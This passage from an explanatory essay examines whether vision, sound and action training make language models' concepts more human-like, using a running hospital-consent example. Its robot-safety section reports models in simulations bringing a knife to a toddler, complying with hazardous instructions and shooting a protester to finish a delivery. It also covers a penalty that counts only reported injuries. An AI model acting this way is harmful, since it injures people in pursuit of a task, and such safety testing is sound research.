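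There is even less evidence that sound helps. GPT-4 did worst on hearing, with a shortfall of 1.11, as one would expect if the problem were a lack of audio training. But OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-4o, on audio as well, and *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found GPT-4o's sensory ratings less human-like than GPT-4's. All the models in that study differed from people more than people differed from one another. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work of Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) propose building separate models of sound and smell to measure how much each sense adds to vision and language. They also ask how much sensory experience language already conveys, because the more it conveys, the less any sense can add.

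### Repairing the gap with human ratings

A model can also learn from the ratings themselves. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini to predict human ratings of 2,358 words on all 11 sensory and motor features. Its agreement with people on 1,572 other words, measured by RSA, rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

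Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings of motor features improved too, from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste improved less than most features, from a correlation of 0.36 to 0.56, probably because people rate nearly all words close to zero for taste, which left the model little variation to learn from.

The training contained no ratings of the test words. To rate "shouter" as people do, the model had to use information it already had about shouters, such as that they are loud and use their mouths. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the model failed to turn such information into human-like ratings. Its ratings before the extra training support this reading. Although GPT-4o-mini accepts images, its ratings for sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−0.08). Wu and colleagues asked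 the models to rate one word at a time, while Xu and colleagues gave them whole lists, which may have made it easier to spread the ratings along the scale.

Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations. But they measured only its ratings, so they can't say whether its internal states changed in the same way. They also tried training the model on 800 multiple-choice questions about the senses instead of on ratings. This barely improved its ratings, and didn't improve them at all on five of the 11 features. They conclude that the form of the training task matters, though the training on ratings used about 26,000 examples, over thirty times as many.

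The repair shows that a model can get some of the benefit of the raters' experience second-hand, from a fairly small amount of data. This weakens any argument that a low score on such a test proves a model needs visual input. The repair doesn't show that grounding is irrelevant, because the people who gave the ratings had bodies and senses.

### Pitch, colour and taste without the senses

Ratings like these test whether a model can identify taste as a way people experience a lemon, but not whether it can identify which tastes are alike. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested the latter in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT models text descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as two sound frequencies or two colour codes, and asked how similar the stimuli were. The table shows the highest correlation with human judgements that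 they report for each quality. They could calculate a human ceiling only for the two datasets they had collected themselves.

| Quality | Best GPT model | Correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | not available |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 | not available |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | not available |
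| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | not available |

The models also reproduced some of the structure of human hearing. Notes an octave apart sound alike to Western listeners even though their frequencies are far apart, and the models rated them as more similar than notes slightly closer together. The human judgements of pitch were new, so the models had not seen them. The models might still have looked up each frequency in a memorised table of musical notes, so Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies slightly off the notes. GPT-4's correlation stayed high, at 0.95.

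Visual training should have given GPT-4 a special advantage only on colour, but its gain over the average of the other models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). Showing it the colours as images didn't help either, since its judgements then correlated with people's at 0.77, compared with 0.79 when it read the colours' names and 0.84 when it read their codes. Even lists of words that people associate with each colour gave a correlation of 0.53.

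So text contains a lot of information about how sensory qualities relate to one another, at least where people can describe them precisely in writing. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note, is harder to put into words, and that may be why the models did worst on it. But without a human ceiling for timbre, it is hard to know how much worse they did than a person would.

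The models were less human-like when they had to draw boundaries between colours. Given 330 colours and a list of 15 names, GPT-4 most often chose "turquoise" for 46 of the colours, while people did so for 15. The boundaries also changed with the language of the question. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues accordingly when asked in Russian. People's colour categories also vary between languages, so a model can't match all of them at once.

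### Which objects belong together

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues studied how text-only and multimodal models organise 1,854 natural objects. They collected 4.7 million judgements, in each of which a model picked the odd one out of three objects. This was less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the researchers needed a way to infer from the sample how the models arranged all the objects.

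The usual method gives each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, one for each dimension, such as how animal-like or how metallic it is. The similarity of two objects is the dot product sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that k is the odd one out is then the probability that i and j are the most similar pair:

P(k is odd) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

A program adjusts the numbers until they predict the recorded choices. Suppose the similarity of a scalpel to a kitchen knife is 3, of a scalpel to a syringe 2, and of a knife to a syringe 1. The syringe is then the odd one out with a probability of 67%, and the knife with 24%. Another learner might know the same facts about scalpels but organise them more by where things are used than by their shape. If it swapped the first two similarities, it would leave out the knife 67% of the time.

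Du and colleagues recovered 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped the objects much as human judgements do. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than the text-only models' choices. This is some evidence that visual training makes the way models group objects more human-like. But the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from images.

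Training on text alone also produced a fairly human-like arrangement of concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations from language models by having them infer which concept a description referred to, and these representations predicted human judgements well. It remains unclear what images add when a model has already been trained on most of what people write about an object such as a scalpel.

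### Models that differ mainly in visual training

Several groups have compared a language model with a vision-language model built from it, so the two differ in little except the visual training, which includes captions and questions.

In earlier comparisons, where the models were less closely matched, vision-trained models had done better. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that OPT-175B, a large text-only model, did nearly as well as people on questions about materials but no better than guessing on those about mass. CLIP and another vision-trained model reached human level on embodied concepts.

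Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, found much smaller differences. They wrote the questions that Wu and colleagues later used, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. In four matched pairs of models, the one with visual training scored 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher, or 2.3 on average. In one pair, the gain was larger for the other senses than for vision. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Newer models may well score higher, but that wouldn't change the gain from visual training in these pairs.

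In another test, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of a sensory word, such as "small", was closer to that of a synonym ("little") than to that of an opposite ("big"). VisualBERT, a version of the language model BERT with visual training, scored 64% overall, compared with 72% for BERT. CLIP had the highest score of all on visual words, 75% compared with BERT's 70%, but scored only 65% on words for the other senses, where BERT scored 75%. CLIP learned its words and images together from the start, so its results fit the idea that perception influences a concept more while the concept is first forming. The results also suggest that learning from captioned images can weaken a model's grasp of the other senses, since the captions probably contain little about smells and sounds. However, CLIP and BERT differ in too many ways to be sure of either explanation.

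Images may instead change how well a model uses what it knows. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, studied seven matched pairs of models. They gave the models text descriptions of scenes and asked questions that required knowing an object's category. If the description mentioned a dog on a surfboard, a question might ask whether there were any mammals in the scene. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four similar questions that replaced the right category with an unrelated one, such as "fruit".

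In six of the seven pairs, the model with visual training did better, even though neither model saw a picture during the test. Qin and colleagues first checked whether the visually trained models simply knew more about categories. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The two models in each pair also arranged the words for categories almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.95 or more. The difference appeared when the models processed a whole question. In the one pair that Qin and colleagues examined in detail, the visually trained model separated questions that named the right category from questions that named a wrong one more cleanly than the text-only model did.

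Here the models already had the distinctions, and images improved how well they used them. One might have expected images to supply missing distinctions without improving the use of existing ones. But the models only had to answer questions, so the result doesn't show that a model that can identify a patient as doubtful would take her off tomorrow's operating list.

The improvement may come from practice with questions rather than from the pictures themselves. Visual training often includes questions about pictured scenes, which could make models better at questions about described scenes. When Qin and colleagues removed the descriptions, most models did little better than chance, which rules out memorised answers but not practice with similar questions. They also found that the visually trained model did better when the members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do. The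 estimated effect of visual similarity was 0.52 for that model and 0.23 for its text-only partner, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance.

A model that receives images or sound also may not rely on them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six vision-language models pictures and text that contradicted each other. An ideal observer would trust each source according to its reliability. As reliability changed, the models shifted their trust in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. They also cite evidence that audio language models answer questions about a voice from its transcript. If the hospital's assistant did this with the consent recording, it would read "I suppose so" and miss how the patient said it.

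### What people blind from birth know

People who have never seen are a natural comparison, because much of what they know about appearances must come from other people's words. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colour concepts much as sighted people do. The results differ for the colours of particular things. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny's research group, in which blind participants found it much harder than sighted ones to group and sort animals by colour. According to Xie and Alanwar, blind people's knowledge of how animals look agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions, but not on colour.

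These findings are compatible. Someone can learn from conversation that orange lies between red and yellow without learning which animals are orange. Shape and texture are also easier than color to work out from other knowledge. If you know that an animal is a bird, you can infer that it has feathers, wings and a beak, but not whether it is brown or blue. Learning through language thus seems to work well for properties that follow from what kind of thing something is, and less well for arbitrary ones.

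This weakens the claim that a learner needs a particular sense to have human-like concepts of what that sense detects, but it doesn't show that text is enough. Blind people touch animals, hear them and share the rest of human life, as Yang and colleagues note, whereas a text-only model has none of this. But the model was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may have learned that a particular bird is blue when a blind person has never been told. The comparison also suggests that sight isn't essential to understanding consent. A blind nurse can hear a long pause, ask what the patient is worried about and judge whether she really agrees.

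### Comparing models with the brain

Brain scans might offer a more direct comparison than ratings or choices. Du and colleagues found that their models' object dimensions corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models and brain scans and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure.

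In 22 of these studies, researchers gave a model and a person the same material, fitted a linear map from the model's internal states to the person's brain activity, and measured how well the map predicted that activity. Several found that larger models predicted it better. But width can inflate these scores, as it does CKA, and when one study compared trained models with untrained models of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, although those models were better at predicting text.

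A linear map can also use only the parts of a model that raise the score. A high score shows that the model contains information related to brain activity, but not that the model organises concepts as the brain does or uses that information when it answers.

### Training a model on human judgements

Developers who want a model to have a human-like arrangement of concepts could train for it directly rather than rely on images to produce it. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) tested how well vision models matched people's odd-one-out choices. Among models trained on ImageNet, larger ones classified photographs more accurately but did not generally match human similarity judgements better. The training objective mattered more than the network's design or size. Models trained on images and text together, or on larger and more varied sets of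 labelled pictures, matched people's judgements substantially better.

Adding language to a vision model may therefore bring it closer to people than adding vision to a language model does. That would make sense, because a photograph contains every difference the camera can detect, and captions and labels record which of those differences people consider worth mentioning.

The researchers then learned a single matrix W from people's choices to transform the representations of all the pictures. The similarity of two pictures with representations xᵢ and xⱼ became (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ), and the program adjusted W until the most similar pair in each triplet was the one people would choose. This substantially increased agreement with people, including on two other sets of human similarity judgements. The matrix can give some features more weight and others less, but it can't separate two pictures that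 the network represents identically.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to fine-tune large vision models. The vision models became more human-like in both broad and fine comparisons and performed better on unfamiliar images. So at least for pictures of objects, becoming more human-like didn't make the models worse at ordinary tasks.

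The hospital could try something similar by showing nurses three recorded consultations at a time and asking which was the odd one out. Their choices could teach a model to put the patient who said "I suppose so" closer to those who refused than to those who readily agreed, provided the model already detected her hesitation. But the nurses might disagree with each other. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that others shared their own. The hospital would therefore need to find out how far its nurses agree about consent before it trained a model to match them.

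## What acting in the world adds

The models in these comparisons learned by reading, watching or listening. A learner that can act can also change something and see what happens. For example, a nurse who doubts that a patient really consents can ask the patient's son to wait outside, then ask the patient again. If the answer changes, she has evidence that the son was influencing it, which she could hardly have got by watching them more closely.

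### Two explanations and one intervention

Suppose the hospital's assistant has videos of 100 consultations, and a relative was in the room for half of them.

| | Long pause before signing | No long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Relative present | 30 | 20 |
| No relative | 10 | 40 |

Patients paused in 60% of the consultations with a relative and 20% of those without. One explanation is that a relative's presence causes pauses, raising the chance that a patient pauses from 20% to 60%. Another is that fear causes them. On this account, 40 of the 100 patients arrive frightened, and only those 40 pause. Thirty of them bring a relative, as do 20 of the other 60 patients. Both explanations fit the table exactly, so a million more videos with the same proportions would not favour either.

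Now the hospital asks all relatives to wait outside. If relatives cause the pauses, 20 patients in 100 will still pause, but if fear causes them, 40 will. Statisticians write P(pause | no relative) for the frequency among patients who happen to come alone, which is 0.2 under both explanations. They write P(pause | do(no relative)) for the frequency when the hospital keeps relatives out, which is 0.2 if relatives cause the pauses and 0.4 if fear does.

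Extra perception can sometimes reveal the cause too. A camera in the waiting room might show which patients were frightened before the consultation began. But someone would have to think of looking for fear, whereas the intervention can show whether relatives cause the pauses even if nobody has guessed the hidden cause. The answer also affects what the hospital should do. If relatives cause the pauses, they may be putting pressure on patients, but if the cause is fear, sending relatives away leaves frightened patients alone.

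### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment to cope with a wide enough range of changes to it. They represent the environment as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility, the score it tries to maximise, depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

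The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. They can also be mixtures, which apply an intervention chosen at random each time. The agent knows which change was made but can't retrain. If it makes the best decision under every such mixture, then for almost all environments its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that affects its utility, with the correct arrows and probabilities.

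The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the assistant books a long or a short appointment for each patient. It scores 1 for giving a long appointment to a patient who pauses or a short one to a patient who doesn't, and 0 otherwise. It should book long appointments whenever the chance of a pause is above one half. With probability q, staff make the patient pause before signing, and otherwise they only keep relatives out. If relatives cause the pauses, the chance of a pause is q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 0.375. If fear causes them, it is q + 0.4(1 − q), which reaches one half at about q = 0.167. Someone who saw only the bookings could work out which explanation the assistant had learned from the value of q at which it switched. An assistant with the wrong explanation would book the wrong appointments whenever q was between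 those two values.

A nearly optimal agent must have learned an approximate causal model, though the model may miss weak causal links. When the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must already know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

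The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to handle interventions on every variable, and the best decision has to depend on the state of the environment. The original theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility, which is rarely true of a robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that do change their environment.

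The theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned by acting, so it would apply equally to an agent that had learned everything by reading. The theorem also takes the variables as given. If one of them is "the patient consented", the agent's decisions may reveal what it has learned about the causes of consent, but not whether it counts the same cases as consent that people do.

A related theorem covers agents that pursue several goals in sequence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that one can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a given outcome by offering the agent choices between goals. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n goals, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the estimate is wrong by at most

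√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the largest error for an outcome with a probability of 0.2 is about 0.06. For an injury with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.005, five times the probability. A very competent agent could therefore still treat a one-in-a-thousand injury as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such estimate is possible for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Their theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption.

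### Learning about causes by reading

A language model can learn about causes without acting, by reading about what happened when other people acted. It could tell whether relatives or fear was the cause, for example, if another hospital had tried keeping relatives out and published the results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Text contains many records of this kind, from clinical trials to accounts of people fixing their software.

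They also showed that a program can learn how to experiment purely by imitation. An expert program faced systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. It changed each variable in turn, then used the results to make one chosen variable as high as possible. The learner trained only by copying the expert's moves. D never affected E in its training examples, even indirectly, but in the test it had to maximise E in systems where D was an important influence on E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. It still had to intervene during the test, because observation alone wasn't enough.

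Explanations can also make up for missing experiments. In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the rewarded object always stood out in all three ways, so programs couldn't tell from the examples which property mattered. Programs that also learned to predict explanations about one property, such as shape or texture, later chose objects by that property. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a written version of a similar task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four examples, it could find the right property by experimenting, even if that property had never been the right one in the examples. It could do this only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

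These were small, tidy systems, and Lampinen and colleagues still expect active learning to produce more robust strategies than passive learning. But the results remove the strongest reason to think a model needs a body to understand causes. A chatbot can intervene without one, for example by asking the patient whether she would like to talk alone.

A body also isn't much help to a learner that lacks suitable variables. To find out whether relatives cause pauses, for example, a learner must first pick out relatives and pauses. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that interventions helped models predict scenes with more agents than they had trained on, but not when the input was raw LiDAR. Learning robust causal representations from such sensors with few interventions proved "practically intractable".

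### What action training does to existing concepts

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly from camera images and written instructions. One example is Google DeepMind's newest robot model, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Developers typically make such a model by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots performing tasks (*Bring Back Language to Actions*, 2026). In many of those recordings, a person steers the robot by remote control, so most action training is closer to the imitation that Lampinen and colleagues studied than to free experimentation.

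Training a vision-language model to control a robot often damages abilities it already had. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared a robot model, OpenVLA-7B, with the vision-language model it was built from. The robot model did worse in nearly every category, with the largest losses in symbolic and abstract ones such as traffic signs, arrows and weather. Only colour did not decline, probably because a robot needs colour to pick up the right object. Action training thus seems to preserve the distinctions that its tasks require. Stacking blocks, for example, doesn't require telling agreement from mere compliance, so training on that task would probably do little to preserve the distinction.

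*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case. After a model called Qwen3-VL was trained on robot data alone, its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the damage. But random yes-or-no guesses would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and we can infer little from its score about which concepts it had lost.

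Some apparent losses of knowledge are easy to reverse. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied models that learned one robot task after another. Their performance on earlier tasks often dropped sharply, but a little retraining quickly restored it. The models had kept much of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it. In other cases, the information itself is lost. *MAPS* (2025) cites work in which a robot model's vision encoder lost much of its detailed information about depth.

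Developers have found several ways to limit the damage. The simplest is to freeze the original model and train only a separate part that produces movements, but *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that this makes the robot worse at its tasks. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes the robot's movements in ordinary words, so the new data resemble what the model has already learned from and the model needs only small changes. In more than 800 experiments with real robots and many tests with pictures, the model kept its core abilities and could follow instructions in several languages. These studies measured what models lost or kept when action training was limited in how much it could change them, and they don't show that acting improves a model's concepts or makes them more human-like.

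General-purpose models can also control robots without robotics training. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks when they moved a robot arm directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. On simple control tasks, most newer models were hardly better than older ones on the first attempt, but improved more on later attempts. They were apparently better at learning from the results of their own actions, the kind of experimentation that Lampinen and colleagues found a model could learn passively.

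### Judging physical danger

A robot's concept of injury is easier to test than its concept of consent, because people mostly agree about what burns or poisons someone. Google DeepMind released its first ASIMOV benchmark with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also proposed written "constitutions" to make robots safer. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They had AI models turn reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments into written scenarios and short videos. Five people then answered questions about each one, and the researchers removed items on which the five disagreed too much.

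In one scenario, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model must name the likely injury and its severity. It then reads about a possible action, such as telling the grandmother, and judges how that would change the risk. In a separate test, the model gets a description of a robot's limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and must point to objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. The table shows results for leading models in September 2025.

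| Task | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92% correct, average of the top three models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge the severity after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct for the best model |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | 164 pictures | Models broke the limits in 39% to 75% of cases |

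The models identified dangers more accurately than they predicted how an action would affect them. Their predictions still scored above the 38% they would have got by always choosing the most common answer, "no effect".

Models also recognised dangers less well in video than in text. The gap was 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. It was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison may favour Gemini because Google's own models wrote the scenarios and generated the videos. A written scenario names the important details, such as a pill and a child's mouth, while a model given a video has to pick them out. A model that could accept video clearly didn't always recognise dangers there that it could recognise in text.

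Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 pictures with constraints, using worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and a penalty for pointing at unsafe objects. It broke the constraints less often than any other major model they tested. It can't have learned much about weights and grippers from 200 pictures, so it probably had most of the information already. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' training on human ratings seems to have brought out information about the senses that a model already had.

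According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), DeepMind's newest release, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, instead addresses resistance to manipulated instructions. Other groups have tested what models do when they control a robot.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both with written questions and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. They were much less safe when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't predict accidents in homes. They also found that the models often misunderstood their surroundings, so a model might bring the knife because it doesn't recognise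 the toddler, rather than because it is indifferent to the toddler's safety.

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation when the instruction describes the danger. In Robocurve's RoboHarm test, three models controlling real robot arms were told to carry out five hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

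*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the robot only had to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. All the models received images from the robot's camera, so access to vision can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is how their developers trained them to behave.

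### Learning that an injury matters

An agent can learn that pushing people injures them without learning to avoid it. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent must have learned the causes of its utility, but not necessarily the other effects of its actions. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that to control its utility when things change, the agent has to know what directly affects that utility, then what affects those things, and so on. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to learn about an injury that never affects its utility.

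Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every second it takes, and a person is standing in a doorway. The robot loses 5 points if it waits for her to move and 2 if it pushes past, which has a 10% chance of injuring her. To lose the fewest points, it should push whether the chance of injury is 1% or 90%, so it doesn't need to learn that chance. If its developers add a penalty of 40 points per injury, the robot loses 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 points on average by pushing, so it should wait. It now has to learn whether the chance of injury is above or below 7.5%, where its best choice changes.

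The details of the penalty affect what the robot learns. If it loses points only when somebody reports an injury, it needs to predict reports, and it loses no points for an injury nobody sees. This is the same problem as the guarded vault, with reports in place of camera footage. Even an accurate penalty only takes away points for injuries and doesn't determine which of them count as harm.

A language model learns by predicting what people write, and people write about being hurt, apologising and refusing to forgive. Anything that affects what they write can help the model predict it. Training on text may therefore do more to make a model track what bothers people than training a robot to stack blocks or deliver packages would. Whether the model then gives that any weight depends on its later training.

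### An experiment that could settle it

No controlled study has tested whether training a model to act brings its moral concepts closer to people's. Such a study could train four copies of one vision-language model on the same simulated hospital tasks, each in a different way.

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Reader | Reads descriptions of everything the actor did and what followed |
| Watcher | Watches video of the same events, with the actor's choices marked |
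| Actor | Chooses its own actions, with rewards for completing tasks |
| Considerate actor | Chooses its own actions, with rewards that also depend on how they affect people |

All four models would also be trained on the same general text and pictures, to limit forgetting. Researchers would then have the models and a large group of people pick the odd one out among cases of harm and consent, and compare the models' agreement with people to the human ceiling. They would also give the models new tasks in which the quickest solution hurts someone in a way that did not appear in training.

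The actor and the watcher had seen the same events, so if the actor grouped cases more like people do, the benefit would come from choosing actions. If the considerate actor hurt fewer people than the actor but grouped cases no more like people do, the reward would have changed how the model used its concepts without making them more human-like.

Simulating the patients would be the hardest part. Researchers can't let a model learn about injury by injuring real people, but a simulated patient objects only to what its designers have made it object to, so the model would learn the designers' concept of harm. A later version could use real patients if the assistant were limited to harmless interventions, such as offering more time or asking again in private, and rewarded for predicting how the patients would answer.

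## Harm, person and consent as abstract concepts

Harm is an abstract concept, which means that its cases share no particular look, sound or feel. A simulated patient can cry out, object or go quiet, but these reactions are not the harm itself. A sleeping patient can be harmed without making a sound, and a child may scream at a vaccination that does him good. Consent is abstract in the same way, and so is "person" in the sense that matters for how we treat someone. It is therefore harder to say what images, sound or action could teach a model about these concepts than about a lemon or a scalpel.

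### Where abstract words get their meaning

Harnad thought abstract words inherit their grounding through definitions, and Piantadosi and Hill think a concept's relations to other concepts are enough. Other theories give experience a larger role. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things through physical ones. For instance, English speakers talk about consent as if it were an object that a patient can give, withhold or take back.

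Theories of grounded cognition go further and treat experiences as part of a word's meaning. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) give the example of "art", which may call up a colourful painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert, as well as related ideas such as creativity. They cite brain studies in which action words activated areas that control movement, and others that link the emotional and social side of abstract words to how the brain senses the body's internal state. These studies don't show that meaning depends on this brain activity, which could instead be a result of understanding the word.

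The theories make different predictions about multimodal training. If conceptual roles are enough, a text-only model should do about as well as one that also learns from images. If remembered situations matter, video of people asking, hesitating and agreeing should help much more than photographs of objects. If feelings inside the body matter, a model will have to learn about them indirectly, from how people look, sound and write when they have them, because cameras and microphones don't record the feelings themselves.

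According to Chlapanis and colleagues, a 2021 study by Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández found that visual training made models' representations more human-like for pairs of concrete words but offered little benefit for abstract ones.

### What models list and what they can rate

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models on a task that psychologists had already given to people. The participant reads an abstract noun and lists four properties, situations or associations that come to mind. For "consent", someone might write "signature", "relief", "talking to a doctor" and "agreement". Another AI model then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or motor, inner states and emotions, social, and verbal associations.

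To compare a model with people, the researchers took each of the four kinds of property and checked whether the nouns for which people gave many such answers were also those for which the model did. They then averaged the four correlations. The table shows the results for three leading models on 293 nouns.

| | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
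| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The highest correlation, 0.375, came from Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. Larger models' lists were not reliably closer to people's. The models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation only to 0.39, so their errors were too similar to cancel out.

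The original study used German nouns and the models read English translations, which may have lowered their scores a little. But a second experiment, with 235 other abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave almost the same result. The best model reached 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92.

Some of the gap that Chlapanis and colleagues describe as specific to abstract concepts seems to come from how models approach the task of listing properties, whether the word is abstract or concrete. In their results for 119 concrete words, the models' correlations with people ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, better than on abstract words but still far below the ceiling of 0.92.

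Changing the instructions had modest effects. When the researchers asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When they asked the models to recall moments of personal experience, all three leading models did worse. Training a model to be an assistant may also lower its score. Given the same prompt, a version of Qwen3-8B without that training scored 0.45, and the assistant version scored 0.36. However, the prompt had to include example answers, which could have steered the untrained version towards more human-like lists.

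The models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. In another task taken from psychology, the models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and other people. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating but only 32% when listing.

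So models have much of the information about how abstract words connect to feelings and social life, but unless prompted, they don't use it as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also found some evidence of this information inside two Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many simpler features. For most of the dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. When they artificially increased the feature that best tracked social content, the model listed more social properties. They call this part exploratory because both models belong to the same family.

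The difference between rating and listing could matter a great deal for the hospital's assistant. It will probably say yes if someone asks whether fear is relevant to a patient's consent, but if asked only to summarise the consultation, it may write about forms and procedures and leave the fear out.

### Two pairs with and without vision

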